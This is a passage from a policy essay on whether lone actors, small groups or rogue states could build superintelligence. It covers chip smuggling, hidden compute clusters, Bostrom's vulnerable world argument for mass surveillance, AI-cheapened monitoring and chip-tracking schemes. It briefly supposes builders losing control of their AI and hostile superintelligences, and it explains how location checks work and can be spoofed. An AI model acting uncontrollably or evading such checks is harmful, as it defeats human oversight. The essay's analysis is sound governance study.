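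Stopping a fixed number of chips from being smuggled gets harder as the industry grows. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A smuggler who wants 10,000 chips therefore has to divert a smaller share of sales every year.

### North Korea, Iran and Russia

North Korea has the money. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimates that North Korea stole about $2 billion of it in 2025. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for the largest theft, about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The government can't spend all of this on chips, because launderers take a share and it also has to fund its missile programme, but a quarter would be $500 million.

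It is harder to establish what North Korea does with AI. Hyuk Kim's 2024 survey of its published research, for the website 38 North, found work on war games and nuclear reactor safety, some of it done with Chinese scholars. The country also has thousands of programmers who take remote jobs abroad under false names. None of this proves that it has trained a large model or owns a large cluster. UN sanctions forbid member states to sell it computers of any kind. It is reasonable to guess that it could get smuggled chips through China, its main trading partner, but no public evidence shows that it has done so on a large scale.

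Iran has a public AI programme but little known hardware. Officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025. The country's best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, opened in 2021 and was slower than 20 H100s combined. Electricity shortages cause summer blackouts in cities. Even so, the analysis firm Elliptic estimated in 2021 that Iran did about 4.5% of the world's Bitcoin mining, which implies several hundred megawatts. The government could therefore find some power for AI.

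Russia is well ahead of both. In 2021 the technology company Yandex built a supercomputer with about 1,600 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, roughly equivalent to 500 H100s. In November 2025 Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, released an open-weight model with about 700 billion weights, which it said it had trained from scratch. There is also better evidence of large shipments to Russia. Bloomberg, citing trade records, reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had sent Russia 1,111 high-end Dell servers in five months, for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight top AI chips, so the shipments may have contained almost 8,900. It is not publicly known where the servers are now or whether anyone has connected them into one cluster.

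The claim that North Korea or Iran could secretly build superintelligence relies on several guesses. The essay series Situational Awareness says both countries might steal a superintelligence's weights, but it gives no evidence that either could train one.

A secret programme would also need people. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier of AI, so a government that recruited the best of them might attract attention. Repeating known methods takes less talent. *Covenant-72B* has nine named authors and *Agora* has twelve, though both teams could publish openly and ask outsiders for help. Russia could probably find enough people to repeat known methods. Iran trains many good engineers, but a large share of them leave.

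China doesn't belong in this group, because companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are among the world's leading developers and the country makes its own AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, controls on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for China to produce chips in large numbers, and the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. *Situational Awareness* argues that China could still compete by stealing American methods and building power plants faster, having added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

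Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would be about a third of China's compute, which implies that China has roughly two million H100-equivalents in total. A policy that keeps 10,000 chips away from a small state could barely affect China, even if it worked perfectly.

### A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s

If one of these states did acquire 10,000 H100s and put them in an unmarked building, the cluster would draw about 14 megawatts. An H100 can draw 700 watts, but a server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, because it also has fans, memory and ordinary processors. Cooling and networking bring the figure to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. South Korean estimates put North Korea's electricity production at about 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and the cluster would use about half a percent of that.

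The cards alone would cost $250 million to $350 million at the prices Spheron found, and complete servers cost more. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* gives a quote of 3.4 million yuan for one H100 server in China in September 2026. If each holds the usual eight chips, 1,250 such servers would cost about $600 million. One quote is weak evidence, as SMM warns, but even $600 million is less than a third of what North Korea allegedly stole in 2025.

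At 40% of peak speed, in 90 days the cluster would do

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8×10^6 seconds) ≈ 3×10^25 FLOP.

This is 1.5 times the roughly 2×10^25 FLOP estimated for GPT-4. The cluster would need four years to repeat the training of Grok 4.

Keeping the cluster running would require frequent repairs. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a 10,000-chip cluster would have about 430 interruptions in 90 days, or one every five hours. Faulty chips or memory caused most of Meta's interruptions. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled systems, according to AP, so the state would need spare parts and its own repair staff.

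The cluster is also small by current standards. In September 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation was xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, 68 times the cluster's power. The difference in computing speed is probably greater, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI put the training speed of one Microsoft site in Atlanta at about 3×10^20 FLOP per second in late 2025, using less precise arithmetic, which chips can do faster. At that speed the hidden cluster's 90 days of work would take 29 hours.

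In 90 days, the state's cluster could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 five times, but anyone can download that model for free. Training a model would waste the state's money unless the result was better than the models it could download. The cluster would be more useful for running many copies of a stolen or downloaded model, or for training that the developers of open-weight models refuse to do.

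A state might split the cluster up to make it harder to notice. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches how a company could spread one 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Splitting a cluster across ten sites of 1.4 megawatts each would be much easier. Barnett worries that each site might be small enough to need no monitoring under a future treaty.

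The last row of the table below uses the earlier example of a made-up company that builds a superintelligence with 10^28 FLOP. It shows how long it would be until each actor could repeat that run within one year, if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

| | Lone actor | Small group | Rogue state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 8 H100s, or 10^23 FLOP a year | 250–380 H100s, or 3–5×10^24 FLOP a year | 10,000 H100s, or 3×10^25 FLOP in 90 days and 1.3×10^26 in a year |
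| Money | $210,000–$315,000 a year in rent | $10 million a year in rent | $250 million for the cards alone, up to $600 million for servers at SMM's quote |
| Skilled people | One | About ten, judging by Lidin and colleagues | Enough to repeat known methods in Russia's case; unknown in North Korea's |
| Electricity | About 11 kW | 350–530 kW, in somebody else's data centre | 14 MW |
| Time before discovery | Unknown; he looks like any other customer | Unknown for a private run; none for an open internet run | Up to about two years for the smuggling AP describes; unknown for the cluster |
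| Wait to repeat a 10^28-FLOP run | 3 to 10 years | 2 to 7 years | 1 to 4 years |

The compute amounts are assumptions about what each actor might plausibly try to get, so a millionaire working alone could belong in the middle column. The discovery row has the least evidence behind it, because it can include only schemes that somebody discovered.

If the compute needed to build superintelligence keeps falling, a lone hacker, a small group and a rogue state will all be able to build it eventually. The state, with a thousand times more compute than the lone hacker, would be able to do so only two to six years sooner.

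### Bombs, nerve gas and centrifuges

Governments have worried for longer about small actors building nuclear and chemical weapons, and three cases show how far knowledge gets someone who lacks the means to build them. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb using only published sources. The laboratory wanted to know whether a small country could do the same, and called the project the Nth Country Experiment. A third physicist joined later.

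They chose a plutonium implosion bomb because the simpler design, the kind dropped on Hiroshima, seemed too easy. When they needed a test, they described it in detail on paper, and the laboratory's specialists worked out the likely result. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

But they never had to produce any plutonium, which is the slow and expensive part for a real country, and they knew from the start that such a bomb was possible. Someone trying to repeat a published method for superintelligence would be in a similar position, with chips in place of plutonium, but someone trying to be first would not, because nobody knows what a working design looks like. A secret AI team would also need enough chips to run its own experiments, because no laboratory would tell it what the results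 would have been.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, had the money and the staff but still got much of the work wrong. It owned hundreds of millions of dollars in assets, recruited trained scientists and built a factory for the nerve gas sarin. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but it had grown a strain used in vaccines, and nobody died. Its attempts with botulinum toxin also failed. The sarin it released in the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands, but it was impure, and a well-made batch could have killed far more.

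Aum's scientists could read the literature, but they lacked the practical skill that people usually learn from someone who has done the work before. Training a large model takes similar skill, which is one reason companies pay so much for experienced researchers. Aum also shows that evidence of a dangerous project can surface without the authorities stopping it in time. Chemical traces of sarin had turned up near its compound months earlier, but the police raided it only two days after the subway attack.

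Some actors can buy both plans and parts, as the customers of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan did. Khan copied the designs of European centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while he worked for a Dutch company in the 1970s. After using the designs for Pakistan's own programme, he and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They began selling to Iran in 1987 and were still in business in October 2003, when Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

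Libya bought thousands of parts from him and even the plans for a bomb, but it had assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges when it gave up the programme in December 2003. Iran, another of his customers, announced in 2006 that it had enriched uranium, 19 years after its first purchase. Both had the plans, but they still had to make thousands of delicate machines work together.

AI chips resemble Khan's centrifuges in some ways. They are physical objects from a small number of factories, a useful cluster needs thousands of them, and ships and middlemen leave records. But centrifuge parts had few legitimate buyers, whereas nearly all AI chips are in legal use. The world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the hidden cluster would be less than a thousandth of that. Chips are also easier to use than centrifuges. They work as soon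 as someone plugs them in and installs free software, and they can train one model after another, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium.

The comparison fails for a finished model. Every customer of Khan's needed new centrifuges, and every bomb needs its own uranium. A model's weights are more like enriched uranium than a blueprint, because the expensive work has already gone into them, but anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost. Stopping one ship in 2003 kept the parts on board from reaching Libya, but seizing a thief's hard disk doesn't remove the copies already made from it.

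A copied model also supplies some of the skill that Aum and Libya lacked, since it can explain each step and correct mistakes. That makes Aum's failures less reassuring about what a small group could do with AI weaker than superintelligence. A copied model helps much less with building superintelligence, because it can explain only what somebody has already worked out, unless it is good enough to do the research itself.

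## Why might the threat justify mass surveillance?

If a copied file or a published method ever allowed one person to do irreparable harm, the police might have no rare material to guard. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom concludes that governments in that position would need the ability to watch everyone in real time.

### If atomic bombs had been easy to make

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are slow and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a different history, in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

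Szilard wants to keep this secret. He can't tell other physicists why they should stop publishing without spreading the idea, but they will carry on if he doesn't tell them. Suppose he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside government laboratories. The universities close their departments, and some of the physicists who lose their jobs guess the reason. Scientists abroad make the same discovery, and before long any inventive student can work it out.

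The government could try to confiscate the ingredients instead, but no modern society can do without metal, and old glass would lie around for decades. Some people would use the bomb out of hatred, some for extortion, and some just to see what happened. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and give up electricity, and the authorities pay informers and execute anyone they catch with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, society falls apart until nobody can assemble a bomb, and the danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make glass.

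### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have not drawn one yet, but if we did, we would not know how to uninvent it.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting more than a decade.

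The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the way the world works now. It has three parts:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
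3. People and governments have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

A weapon can be a black ball even if it is harder to make than the glass-and-battery bomb. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could use that year to make a germ that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few more years. Superintelligence would be more like the germ, since a single one might be enough to destroy civilisation.

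He calls the hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### How small risks add up

Suppose 10,000 people or groups are capable of causing a catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in any given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does it within a year is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

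Almost all of the 10,000 are harmless, but their combined risk over ten years is 63%.

Both starting numbers are made up, and the result depends heavily on them. The risk would be 0.1% a year with 100 capable actors, but a catastrophe within the year would be almost certain with a million. Byrnes's guess of tens of thousands of actors, which assumes a cheap method that everybody knows, would put the risk from superintelligence at or above the level in the example.

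If the police stop some of the attempts, the risk in the example changes as follows:

| Share of attempts stopped | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years | Risk in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

In this example, preventing nine out of ten attempts would leave civilisation with a less than even chance of surviving the century, although a police force that prevented nine out of ten murders would be considered exceptionally good. Bostrom therefore asks for more reliable policing than any country has ever had.

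### Why Bostrom ends up with policing

Bostrom first considers measures less drastic than mass surveillance. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die. Censorship can only delay a discovery, because somebody else will make it again. Restricting materials works for uranium but not for something as common as glass. Giving up technological development would mean stopping invention nearly everywhere, which he considers a catastrophe in itself. He favours slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development, but this may only delay the danger.

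Governments could also try to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction. Bostrom suggests that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. It might take one, if each can kill everybody, or hundreds, if each can destroy a single city. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale that covers six factors of ten. Halving the number of attackers then makes a difference in only log₁₀(2)/6, or about 5%, of cases. On a scale of three factors of ten it makes a difference in 10%. (In the example of the 10,000 actors, halving would help much more, because an attacker comes along only about once in ten years.)

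He thinks the two remaining measures would work against most black balls: preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone from committing a grave crime, and global governance strong enough to make every state take part.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates extreme preventive policing with an imaginary "freedom tag", which everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones continuously upload encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send a drone or the police.

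People could take the tag off only in places with other sensors, which would include most buildings and cars. Software would blur intimate parts of the body and could hide faces until an investigator needed them. AI and human supervisors would watch the officers for abuse. Encryption would not help somebody training an AI at home, because the cameras would see his screen and what he typed. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how governments could misuse such a system.

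He calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, a price he supposes the system might reach, not an estimate of its current cost. For today's population of roughly 8.2 billion, that is about $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks that at that price the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

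He also considers cheaper versions, in which a government tags only the people who worry it or jails anyone who seems more than 1% likely to try to destroy a city. He predicts that after losing a few great cities, the public would probably accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

Bostrom's paper gives a reason in favour of mass surveillance but does not recommend it, leaving open whether the reasons against it are stronger. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control everyone's life, and that people who are always being recorded may become timid and conventional.

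Bostrom's most controversial suggestion is that a government could build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off. A dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react, but building the system takes years, so a government that waits for proof of the danger would be too late. Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", meaning that somebody could impose a tyranny just by switching the system on. He hopes that technical safeguards could reduce that risk, for example by requiring several independent bodies to agree before anybody can see the recordings, but he doesn't know whether they would work in practice.

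### The same argument for superintelligence

Applied to the lone hacker or small group, the argument for mass surveillance has five premises:

1. Small actors can build superintelligence.
2. If enough of them can, at least one will.
3. A single success could do irreversible harm.
4. Nobody could defend against it.
5. Watching people would reveal the builder in time to stop him.

OpenAI's leaders relied on similar reasoning in 2023 when they wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance. But Bostrom doesn't make this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He mentions superintelligence mainly in a note about a race between leading developers, in which one developer launches an unsafe system because it fears a more reckless rival will overtake it. That danger comes from the incentives of powerful actors, and he thinks more domestic surveillance might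 worsen conflicts between them.

The claim that small actors can build superintelligence is much more plausible if it allows them to finish years after the leading developers. It supports surveillance of private homes only if small actors can build superintelligence without thousands of chips.

### Does anyone want to destroy the world?

Very few people want to kill everyone, and those who do are rarely competent, as Aum Shinrikyo's failures showed. People who use violence for a political goal need survivors who can grant it, so governments can sometimes negotiate with them. Only people who want destruction for its own sake are impossible to bargain with, and they may struggle to recruit skilled colleagues.

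Robin Hanson, who had argued against the basement scenario in 2008, responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He doubted the common belief that technology is making small groups deadlier, because he had never seen data showing this trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking. He quotes the futurist Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapon lethality through history rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heaviest weapons need large crews. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

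This is good evidence that the danger has not been growing steadily, but weaker evidence about a black ball, which would by definition break with the past. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that a thief doesn't pay what a weapon cost to build, which also applies to someone who steals model weights.

The more serious problem with relying on people's good intentions is that a builder who means no harm may lose control of what he has built, as in the parable of the Model T nuke. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 capable actors build a system each year, and each has a 1% chance of such an accident. The risk of at least one accident is then about 63% a year. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but far more people want a powerful AI than want a massacre, so accidents could easily be a larger risk than deliberate attacks.

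Bostrom classifies disasters that need no ill-intentioned actor as the limiting case of the easy bomb. To prevent such disasters, surveillance would have to cover everyone who builds AI, including thousands of respectable researchers.

### Could those with stronger AI defend everyone else?

Even a hostile superintelligence that a newcomer built with a hundred chips might do limited harm if the leading companies or states already had better superintelligences and had used their head start to prepare.

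This defence works only if the leaders control their own systems and attack isn't much easier than defence. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) doubts that defenders will always have a chance. He expects superintelligence to hasten the discovery of "recipes for ruin", which are cheap, simple instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. Some might be "dominant", meaning that hardly any defence would work against them. His most plausible candidate is a self-replicating machine that spreads like a new form of life. A small actor who found such a recipe would need only an AI good enough to carry it out, even if the leaders had better ones.

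Nielsen admits that his belief in such recipes rests largely on intuition, which varies with people's training. He suspects that economists worry less than physicists because they have less sense of how much potential is hidden in matter. His best example of a hidden danger is the atomic bomb, which Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert and senior American commander, predicted would never go off. But the bomb also shows that an enormously destructive weapon need not be cheap.

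Mass surveillance may also return if the leading AI developers use their own systems for defence. Using a superintelligence to find every dangerous project, as Altman partly proposed in 2015, would require letting it search everywhere. The system would belong to a company or a great power, and few outsiders could check what else it was being used to find.

### Adapting during the head start

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, has proposed a less intrusive way to use the time before a capability spreads. This "adaptation buffer", as she calls it, begins when a leading developer first shows that a capability is possible and ends when almost anybody can afford it. Toner argues that permanently preventing the spread is unrealistic, and that governments should use the buffer to make the capability less dangerous by the time everybody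 has it.

It is fairly clear how to guard against the misuse of weaker AI. Developers can use a new model to repair software before criminals have a similar one, and companies that make DNA to order can check who is ordering what. But criminals may be only a few months behind, and a hospital may take longer than that to replace an old computer system.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a broader case for resilience, which means reducing the harm an attack does and recovering quickly from it. They regard AI as a normal technology whose effects will spread gradually, and are sceptical of the idea of a sudden superintelligence. They argue that restrictions that keep powerful AI from most people would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few organisations, whose failures would affect everyone. They prefer many separate defences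 close to where the harm occurs. Email filters, for example, can block a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Resilience has an advantage over surveillance when nobody knows which threat is coming. Better disease monitoring helps against natural epidemics, laboratory accidents and terrorist attacks, and it can be useful even if superintelligence is never built. Resilience also has some historical support. Nielsen observes that violence between people has fallen over the past few centuries even as technology gave individuals more power, and credits norms and institutions that kept increasing what he calls the supply of safety. He doesn't think this will continue by itself, because markets don't pay for every kind of safety that society needs.

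However, societies usually become resilient by learning from disasters, which they cannot do if a disaster kills everyone. Adaptation is therefore the better policy for AI that can do great but limited harm, while its value against a superintelligence depends on whether any defence can be built. The buffer still weakens Bostrom's argument about timing, since a superintelligence in a large company would give far more warning than a blog post about a deadly germ.

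Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, would start even earlier. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as a blind draw from an urn, and proposes that researchers first map possible technologies and how they depend on each other, marking the dangerous branches. A good mechanic, he says, knows which parts of a car tend to fail and doesn't monitor them all. A map would help governments concentrate on a few fields instead of watching whole populations. For superintelligence, the map would have to show whether it can be built with few resources, which nobody knows, and a map good enough to show that would also help anyone who wanted to build it.

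### Ten guilty people among ten million

Suppose that, despite these objections, a government watches 10 million people, of whom 10 intend to build something catastrophic. Its system detects 99% of the guilty and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent, which would be impressive for software that judges intentions. It will flag about 10 guilty people and

0.001 × 9,999,990 ≈ 10,000

innocent ones. A person on the list has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being guilty. That is ten times as many innocent people per plotter as the public would tolerate jailing in Bostrom's prediction.

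The government would investigate the people on the list before arresting anyone. If a second, independent check correctly classifies 99% of the innocent and 99% of the guilty, it would leave about 100 innocent people on the list, along with nearly all of the guilty. At two days of work per case, about 90 full-time investigators could check the whole original list in a year, so false alarms don't make such a system impossible for a rich state.

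But the freedom tag would assess people continuously. If the software reassessed people daily with the same error rate, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, and about three in ten innocent people would come under suspicion at least once a year. The second check may also repeat the first check's mistakes. An amateur who rents chips at night and encrypts his files may look suspicious to a program and to a detective for the same reasons.

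Missed cases matter even more if one success is irreversible. With 99% detection, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one of the 10 guilty people escapes detection. A more sensitive system would reduce that chance but would normally raise more false alarms. Somebody clever enough to build a superintelligence might also be good at fooling a classifier, or might infiltrate the monitoring station.

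### Other countries' governments

A state that can put tags on its own citizens still can't put them on the staff of a hostile government's laboratory. North Korea already watches its population closely, but if its government secretly tried to build superintelligence, the people doing the watching would work for that same government.

A rogue state could probably repeat a leading company's work years before a lone actor could. Surveillance at home would guard against the lone actor, so a country that had eliminated its citizens' privacy would still have to deal with the rogue state first.

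Bostrom sees this gap, so he pairs preventive policing with global governance. He argues that for the most dangerous technologies, it would be intolerable for even one state to refuse to monitor its people, including on the grounds that its constitution protects privacy. He compares such a state to a failed state that harbours pirates. Under his hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on all the other states in an emergency would be sufficient. This position is consistent, but imposing anything on a government with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war that the policy is supposed to prevent.

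### When the cure is the catastrophe

A government that sees everything could make itself impossible to remove, because opponents couldn't meet, officials couldn't leak, and soldiers couldn't plan to disobey without being detected. Earlier tyrannies ended when rulers died, lost wars or lost control of their own people. A tyranny that could see everything its subjects did, with no free countries outside it, might never end.

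Hanson mainly objects that Bostrom looks harder for new benefits of stronger government than for new dangers. Bostrom said little about the dangers on the grounds that people already know them well. Hanson replies that futuristic kinds of control may have drawbacks nobody has thought of yet. He also cites the legal saying that bad cases make bad law, because it may be very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against one that calls for less.

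To put the trade-off into numbers, suppose a surveillance system has a 1% chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny, or 63% over a century. If it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have a 9.5% chance of happening each year, as in the example of the 10,000 actors, someone might accept that risk. If the chance of catastrophe is only 0.1% a year, the system would be ten times as likely to produce a tyranny as to prevent a catastrophe. No one has a reliable estimate of either number, so people with the same values can reach opposite conclusions.

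Surveillance might even increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule turns some people into would-be destroyers. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. It is plausible that oppression radicalises some of its victims, but a novel isn't evidence of how often this happens. A system that stopped 90% of attempts but made attempts ten times as common would leave the risk unchanged. Bostrom thinks policy can do little to reduce the number of would-be destroyers, and he doesn't consider that his own remedy might increase it.

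Mass surveillance would have drawbacks even if the government stayed democratic. The legal scholar Neil Richards argues that people need privacy to try out new and unpopular ideas, and that surveillance pushes people towards the mainstream. Officials would also be strongly tempted to use the cameras for lesser crimes, since the system would already be there and each new use would cost little. Bostrom counts the reduction in ordinary crime as a benefit, but the same efficiency would be disastrous in a country where the government treats peaceful protest as a crime.

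### AI makes watching cheap

Until recently, secret police needed people to do the watching, which limited how much they could watch. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's security service, had about 90,000 full-time employees and roughly twice as many informers in a country of 16 million, and they still couldn't read or listen to everything.

Language models remove much of this limit. Suppose a person's messages and calls come to 20,000 words a day. An employee reading 250 words a minute would need 80 minutes to read them, and so could keep up with six people in an eight-hour day. Watching 10 million people would take well over a million employees. A year of one person's words is about 10 million tokens. Some small models cost 10 cents per million tokens in 2025, so a computer could read the year's words for about a dollar per person, or $10 million for the whole population. Collecting and transcribing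 everything would cost more, and continuous video much more, but a government could monitor words alone for a small fraction of Bostrom's $140.

Much of the data for mass surveillance is already for sale. American agencies have bought location and internet records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but an AI can combine thousands of them to show where someone goes, who they meet and what they read.

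In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought over who decides whether AI may be used for mass surveillance. The Defense Department had used Anthropic's Claude since March 2025 and later demanded to use it for any lawful purpose. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

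Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that he supported lawful foreign intelligence work but that mass domestic surveillance could undermine democratic values. Officials had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. Amodei called these threats contradictory because they treated the company as a security risk and its product as essential to national security.

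On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was ordering the designation (Anthropic, *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, 2026), and a formal letter followed on 4 March. Its practical effect was narrower than the label suggests. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said it applied only to customers who used Claude directly in their contracts with the department.

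Two federal courts then reached different conclusions under separate laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her as writing that the "empty invocation of national security" gave the government no right to retaliate against critics. She also pointed out that officials were still discussing working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which they would be unlikely to do if they really feared sabotage.

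In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law concerns what a company does, not why. It thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national security work. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

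The dispute over the department's demand for all lawful uses is relevant to Bostrom's case for surveillance because he expects that societies may drift into near-total monitoring out of convenience, without a major scare. A government that can already read everyone's messages for a dollar per person would need only a new reason to do so, and fear of a secret superintelligence could provide one. The dispute itself had nothing to do with lone hackers or superintelligence, and the demand doesn't prove that the department planned mass surveillance of Americans.

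A single company's refusal is also a weak barrier, since a government can buy a different model or download an open-weight one. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, welcomed Judge Lin's ruling. But he argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that people's privacy shouldn't depend on contract negotiations between the military and an AI company, and that Congress should set the limits by law.

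## What would governments have to monitor, and what do they monitor now?

Most plans for catching a secret AI project would have governments monitor chips instead of people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why chips are the easiest part of AI to control. Large numbers of them are detectable because they fill big buildings and use a lot of power. Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. Anyone can count chips and measure their speed. Very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces most of the best AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

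Methods and weights are much harder to control because people can copy them easily. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, then a new method of encryption.

Sastry and colleagues focus on industrial-scale AI, and they expect governments to need other policies for dangerous models that take little compute. Monitoring chips would therefore work well against a builder who needs thousands of them but poorly against one who needs eight.

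### Registers and location checks

A chip register would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. Governments could build much of it from manufacturers' sales records, and Barnett expects new chips to be much easier to track than those already sold. No worldwide register exists yet, and one started today would miss the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably moved to China. Those chips will become a smaller share of the world's supply, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the danger depends on their number, not their share. A register also wouldn't show what owners do with their chips.

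A location check can show that a chip has left the country its buyer named. In the strictest version, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer without the key.

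This works well for a chip that a company in Malaysia bought and then sent to China, but it does nothing about someone who trains something dangerous on chips he keeps where he said they would be.

The American chip industry has disagreed about whether location checks are ready. In March 2026 its trade association, which includes Nvidia, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips must use its location-tracking software, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. That supports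 Foster's account, but companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia are easier to track than smugglers. Scher and colleagues add that the owner of an older chip could refuse the software update. They think software tracking would work against private groups but not against a determined state.

### Customer records in the cloud

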